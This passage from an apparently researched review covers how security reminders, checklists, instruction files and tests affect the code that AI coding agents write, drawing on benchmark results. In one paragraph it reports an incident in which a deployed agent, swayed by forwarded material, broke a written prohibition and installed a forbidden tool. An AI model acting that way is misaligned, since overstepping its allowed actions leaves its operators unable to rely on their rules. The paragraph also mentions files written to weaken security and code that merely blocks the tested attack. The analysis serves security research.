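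But the reminder is perfect only in its choice of subject. For the shop's order page, it would be something like "avoid incorrect authorization", without specifying that customers may open only their own orders or that the warehouse needs the address but not the payment details. A misuse case about the nosy customer is less likely to be about the right attack, but it contains more information about the shop.

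So the results with named weaknesses give a reasonable upper limit on the benefit of choosing the right subjects, but a poor estimate of the benefit of describing them well. The BaxBench tasks cannot measure the benefit of good descriptions because they test common weaknesses in applications that have no real owner with their own rules. If a model mostly needs the subject named, real authors should expect somewhat worse results than the benchmark figures. But if the model mainly lacks facts about the business, a good domain-specific line could help more than any of these reminders.

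### A checklist delivered to the agent

Farinha tested something closer to a security checklist, a manual of security requirements that Farinha wrote and that an agent can query. A program matches words in the task to groups of requirements and returns those that seem to apply. It provides no example code and uses no information about the benchmark's tests. The manual resembles the forms that Villamizar and colleagues gave to human reviewers, except that the agent receives the requirements before it writes anything.

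On 59 short Python tasks from a benchmark called DualGauge, the share of tasks for which the model's code passed every security test rose from 44.1% to 78.0% when it had the manual. The gain was largest for subjects that the model otherwise neglected. For log injection, in which an attacker inserts false entries into a log, its code passed none of the nine tests without the manual and all nine with it. Catalogues helped human experts in much the same way.

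However, fewer programs worked. The number that passed all the functional tests fell from 25 to 20, and the number that passed everything rose only from 12 to 18, which could be chance. The same thing happened on BaxBench, where Claude Opus 4.5 wrote one solution for each of 28 scenarios:

| Security text | Works | Works and is secure | Secure share of working code |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26 | 17 | 65% |
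| Requirements from the manual | 21 | 18 | 86% |
| Weaknesses named | 27 | 23 | 85% |

Judged by the last column alone, a general checklist did as well as perfect foresight, but in the column before it, the checklist gained one application. When Claude Code wrote the applications with a newer model, the number that both worked and were secure fell with the checklist, from 16 to 15 in one web framework and from 18 to 16 in another.

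In the run with Claude Opus 4.5, six applications that had worked without the checklist stopped working with it. In four of these, the code was stricter than the task required. One application required passwords of at least eight characters, while the functional test used "pass1". Another wouldn't start because the secret key the benchmark supplied was only 11 characters long. It is hard to blame the model for these failures, since the task hadn't specified a minimum length. The security requirements happened to contradict functional requirements that the task left unstated.

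A real shop would have the same problem if its existing customers had short passwords. An agent that read "require strong passwords" in the instruction file could lock them all out. Whoever writes the file can avoid this by stating the exception for existing customers as well as the rule.

Farinha tested a manual he had written himself, with one solution per task. A stricter application can also look safer than it is. In the run with Claude Opus 4.5, ten of the applications written with the manual could not be tested with every attack because they refused inputs that the attacks needed, compared with five of those written without it. The evidence that a checklist makes code more secure is therefore fairly good on one benchmark and only suggestive on the other, and neither benchmark shows a clear gain in software that is both secure and usable.

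### When the existing code sets a bad example

Most developers ask an agent to extend a project that already has code in it, and some of that code may be insecure. Sun and colleagues tested the effect of existing code in their web tasks by putting up to five finished applications next to the empty folder where the agent was to work. The new application didn't depend on the others, and the prompt didn't mention them. Insecure applications still lowered the share of solutions that worked and were secure by 3.4 points on average, and secure ones raised it by 4.4.

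The effect was much larger when the agent needed the surrounding code. In 20 pairs of tasks from real C and C++ projects, the agent filled the same gap twice, once with secure versions of similar code elsewhere in the project and once with insecure versions. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the share of secure solutions fell from 91% with the secure versions to 42% with the insecure ones. The average drop across five models was 35.4 percentage points.

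Two of the tested instructions resemble lines that developers put in instruction files. One told the agent to follow the structure and style of the existing code. This made secure neighbours more helpful and insecure ones more harmful, doubling GLM 5.3's loss from insecure neighbours from 4.5 to 9 points. The other told the agent to be careful with existing code and not to copy its bugs. This returned Claude Opus 5 to its level with no neighbours, helped GLM 5.3 a little and made no difference to GPT-5.6 Sol. It also reduced the benefit of secure neighbours compared with the style instruction, so the agents seem to have relied less on existing code in general rather than rejecting only the bad parts.

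The general reminder reduced the harm from insecure code but didn't remove it. If the shop's older order pages lack the ownership check, an instruction to "follow existing patterns" could therefore spread the omission to new pages. A survey that counts security instructions would miss this line because it isn't about security. Fixing the old pages might help more than adding a reminder, particularly since the agent would then have a correct example to copy.

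### Experiments on instruction files

Apart from Farinha's checklist, these reminders were in the prompt for a single task. The best-known experiments on instruction files did not measure security.

Summaries of *Evaluating AGENTS.md* disagree about how the files affect task completion, though not about the higher cost. The paper's conference abstract says that the files tend to lower the share of tasks an agent completes. Kearns reported in August 2026 that neither the small loss with a model's draft nor the small gain with the developers' own file was statistically significant, but that the developers' files did significantly better than the drafts. A summary could therefore accurately report a harm, a benefit or no effect, depending on which comparison it used.

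The same experiment partly supports the view that instruction files should contain what the agent can't find elsewhere. Agents generally followed specific instructions, but an overview of the repository didn't help them find the right code faster. When the researchers deleted all the other documentation, the instruction files drafted by the model improved success by 2.7% on average. A rule that only the shop owner knows is the extreme case, because the agent can't look it up anywhere.

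McMillan (2026), in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, tested whether the layout of a configuration file affects how reliably an agent follows it. In 1,650 Claude Code sessions, the file told the agent to begin every function with the comment `// @tracked`. No agent wrote this comment without the instruction, so its presence showed that the agent had followed the file. McMillan varied the file's length from 25 to 500 lines, the position of the instruction, the number of files, and whether a second file contradicted the instruction.

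None of the four factors made a detectable difference. The statistics favoured no effect for length and contradiction, but were inconclusive for position and number of files. This does not necessarily conflict with the finding that models meet each requirement less reliably as the prompt contains more of them, because McMillan tested one trivial instruction among lines about the project, rather than twenty demands on the same piece of code.

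Compliance did depend on how much the agent had already written. Each further function in a session lowered the odds of compliance by about 5.6% on average, though the decline was uneven and often began within the first few functions. McMillan noticed this only while analysing the results, so it still needs a separate test. If the pattern also holds for ownership checks, the later functions in a long session would need the closest review. That is far from certain, because adding a comment requires no judgment, while an agent has to recognise that a function handles somebody's order before it can protect it.

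*Harness-IF* (2026) covers a much wider range of instructions, with 256 scored rules on areas such as code style, workflow and tool use, but security is not one of its categories. Two experiments did look at security. *Security Impact of Coding Agent's Memory Files* (Santos de Moura, Güler and Noller, 2026) found that instruction files written to weaken security changed the share of secure answers by −8 to +6 points, which was within the range expected by chance. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) tested a 278-word rules file at a security boundary, but the results did not show whether the file had any effect.

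Security lines in instruction files may still have an effect. Both experiments were small for the effects they were meant to detect, and a helpful line about the shop's own rules may work differently from either kind of file. Reminders have worked in prompts, but that is not yet evidence that the same words work in AGENTS.md.

Any experiment that settles this will also need to separate the effect of the text's content from the effect of reasoning before writing code. *Specification Before Generation* (2026), which tests a fixed set of seven constraints on tasks involving money, time, repeated requests and access, cites a relevant study by Garg. Garg found that, on easy tasks, much of the apparent gain from a specification also appeared when the model reasoned first without one. The study also found that a specification worked better as a governing document in a separate step than as the same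 text inside the prompt.

### "Obtain password" in four forms

Suppose the shop's developer has worked through Sindre and Opdahl's misuse case about the operator's stolen password and wants to pass the result to an agent. The developer could write at least four kinds of text:

| Form | Text for the agent |
|---|---|
| Attack story | An intruder on the network copies traffic to the shop, finds the operator's name and password, and logs in as the operator without anybody noticing. |
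| Prohibition | Never accept the operator's password over an unencrypted connection. |
| Positive rule | Operator login uses an encrypted connection and asks for a new one-time code after the password. |
| Test | Log in with the operator's correct password and a code that has already been used. The shop must refuse. |

These four versions express different requirements. The prohibition stops the intruder from reading the password on its way to the shop, but doesn't help if the operator reuses that password on another site that leaks it. The positive rule covers this case because a stolen password is no longer enough to log in, but it commits the shop to one-time codes, the sort of design decision that Sindre and Opdahl wanted to postpone. The test checks only whether an old code still works, so it would not detect an unencrypted login page.

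Only the story mentions that nobody notices the intruder. An agent that reads it might add an alert for unusual logins, which the other three forms don't call for, but it might still leave the connection unencrypted.

No one seems to have tested how a coding agent responds to a misuse case, which describes an attack as a story, compared with other wording. The benchmarks name a type of weakness, which is roughly the title of a misuse case without the story. The story could help the agent recognise a dangerous situation, or it could take up space that would be better used for a plain rule.

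The named-weakness reminders are mostly evidence about prohibitions, because they tell the model what to avoid. They show that prohibitions can improve security, sometimes by a lot and sometimes hardly at all. The warning against copying bugs is also a prohibition, and its results varied by model. None of these experiments compares a prohibition with the same rule stated positively, so they can't show whether a security instruction works less well when it begins with "never".

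The main evidence against relying on prohibitions is a single incident. *Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (2026) describes an agent that had a general instruction to be resourceful and a specific one not to install a certain tool. After someone forwarded it ordinary material that made the first instruction seem more relevant, it disobeyed the second. The paper concludes that software, not text, should enforce prohibitions. One incident can show that an agent may break a written prohibition, but not how often this happens or whether a positive rule would have worked better.

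A prohibition is easier to follow if it includes an alternative. *AgentGuard* (2026) turns agents' past mistakes into rules with a fixed set of parts: when the rule applies, what not to do, when an exception holds and what to do instead. Its rules limit an agent's conduct, but the format would suit the shop's product too:

```
When:    handling an operator login
Do not:  accept a password over an unencrypted connection
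Unless:  the automated tests are running on this machine
Instead: refuse the request and start no session
```

The line beginning "Unless" addresses the problem in Farinha's experiment, where a strict rule broke software that was lax for a legitimate reason. The format alone doesn't establish whether agents follow it more reliably than a single sentence.

The best evidence on **positive rules** is Farinha's checklist, which consists largely of requirements and controls to put in place. It improved security but made some programs too strict. McMillan's comment instruction is also a positive rule, and it shows at least that agents often obey one when compliance is easy. These benchmarks don't include the kind of positive rule a developer would most want to test, which is a domain-specific one such as "an order page opens only for the account that placed the order and the staff who ship it".

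Unlike the other forms, a test is still useful if the agent ignores it, because the developer can run it after the agent has finished. When Dilgren and colleagues gave an agent insecure code, security tests and a budget of $3 per task, it repaired 10 of 31 BaxBench applications. It repaired none of the 43 pieces of code from large projects, although it also received the crash report and the line where the program failed. The models are now old, and newer ones would probably do better. Even so, a developer who saw those 43 tests fail would have known not to release the code, and a reminder could not have guaranteed that.

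Enforcing a check can matter as much as having one. *EviACT* (2026) compares two versions of an agent that repairs bugs. Both ran the same checks, such as whether the code compiled and the tests passed. In one version, a failed check stopped the agent from moving on, while in the other, the agent only saw the result. The enforced version solved 81.0% of 300 tasks and the advisory one 72.7%. These were not security tasks, but the result suggests that connecting a security test to the agent's workflow would work better than describing it in a file. Such a test would also cover many rules that Claude Code's built-in settings can't apply.

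A test can still be too narrow. An agent could pass the test for customers 17 and 18 by blocking that one combination and leaving every other order open. When Sun and colleagues used Claude Code to prepare secure versions of their applications, they inspected each change to make sure it repaired the flaw rather than just blocking the tested attacks. The shop's developer would need to do the same, or have the test create new customers and orders each time.

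### Whether a model can find the requirements itself

Somebody has to think of the requirement before writing any of these texts. A model could do part of that work, and Zhao and colleagues tested this directly in the condition where the agent picked likely weaknesses. Before programming, the agent read the request, explored the code and chose from the benchmark's full list of weaknesses.

The model chose 7.2 weaknesses per task on average, while the tests targeted 1.1, yet it often missed the targeted ones. Its choices included about 67% of the targeted weaknesses when its code worked and was secure, compared with 56% when the code worked but was insecure. Human authors also produce long lists with gaps.

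Yet the agent's own list led to 27 secure solutions out of 186, almost as many as the 28 produced when the prompt named the weakness. Zhao and colleagues suggest that choosing the weaknesses made the agent think about the risk in this particular code, which a label in the prompt did not. If so, the agent benefits from the exercise much as a person benefits from writing misuse cases. But only 93 solutions worked when the agent made its own list, compared with 103 when the prompt named the weakness and 106 with a general reminder.

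Reading the code can also reveal a requirement that nobody wrote down. In one task Compagna describes, an agent had to add a page showing the error log of Home Assistant, a home automation system. The original version had let anybody on the network read the log. Fable 5.1 spent its first 38 steps reading, found that files served in the obvious way would bypass the login check, and built the page so that it required a login. No other combination of agent and model on Endor Labs' list solved this task securely, although the other agents had the same code available.

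Asking agents to review their code afterwards may be more reliable than asking them to anticipate security flaws. Sun and colleagues showed agents insecure C and C++ code that the agents had just written and asked them to look for bugs. The agents identified the flaw in 69.9% of cases. When asked to explain the code, they said in 76.5% of cases that they had followed similar code elsewhere. They could often recognise a flaw that they hadn't looked for while writing. The 69.9% figure covers only insecure code, so it doesn't measure how often a reviewing agent would wrongly flag secure code.

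*Specification-Driven Development Benchmark* (2026) describes a process in which a model derives security requirements from a project's business rules, technical documents and database design, and a human expert reviews them before a model writes the code. The expert can correct a draft instead of writing the requirements from scratch. But as with any checklist that someone else has filled in, a reviewer notices the listed items more easily than the missing ones.

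None of these experiments had a model draft misuse cases. They also didn't test asking the person who knows the requirements, which is the part of elicitation that matters most when those requirements are domain-specific. The benchmarks give the model a fixed description and nobody to question. In McMillan's experiment, one model sometimes replied with a clarifying question instead of code, and those sessions produced nothing to score because nobody was there to answer.

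A model could plausibly ask the shop's owner, "Does everyone in the warehouse need to see the payment details?" To test whether it would, a benchmark could include a simulated owner who knows the warehouse rule and reveals it only when asked.
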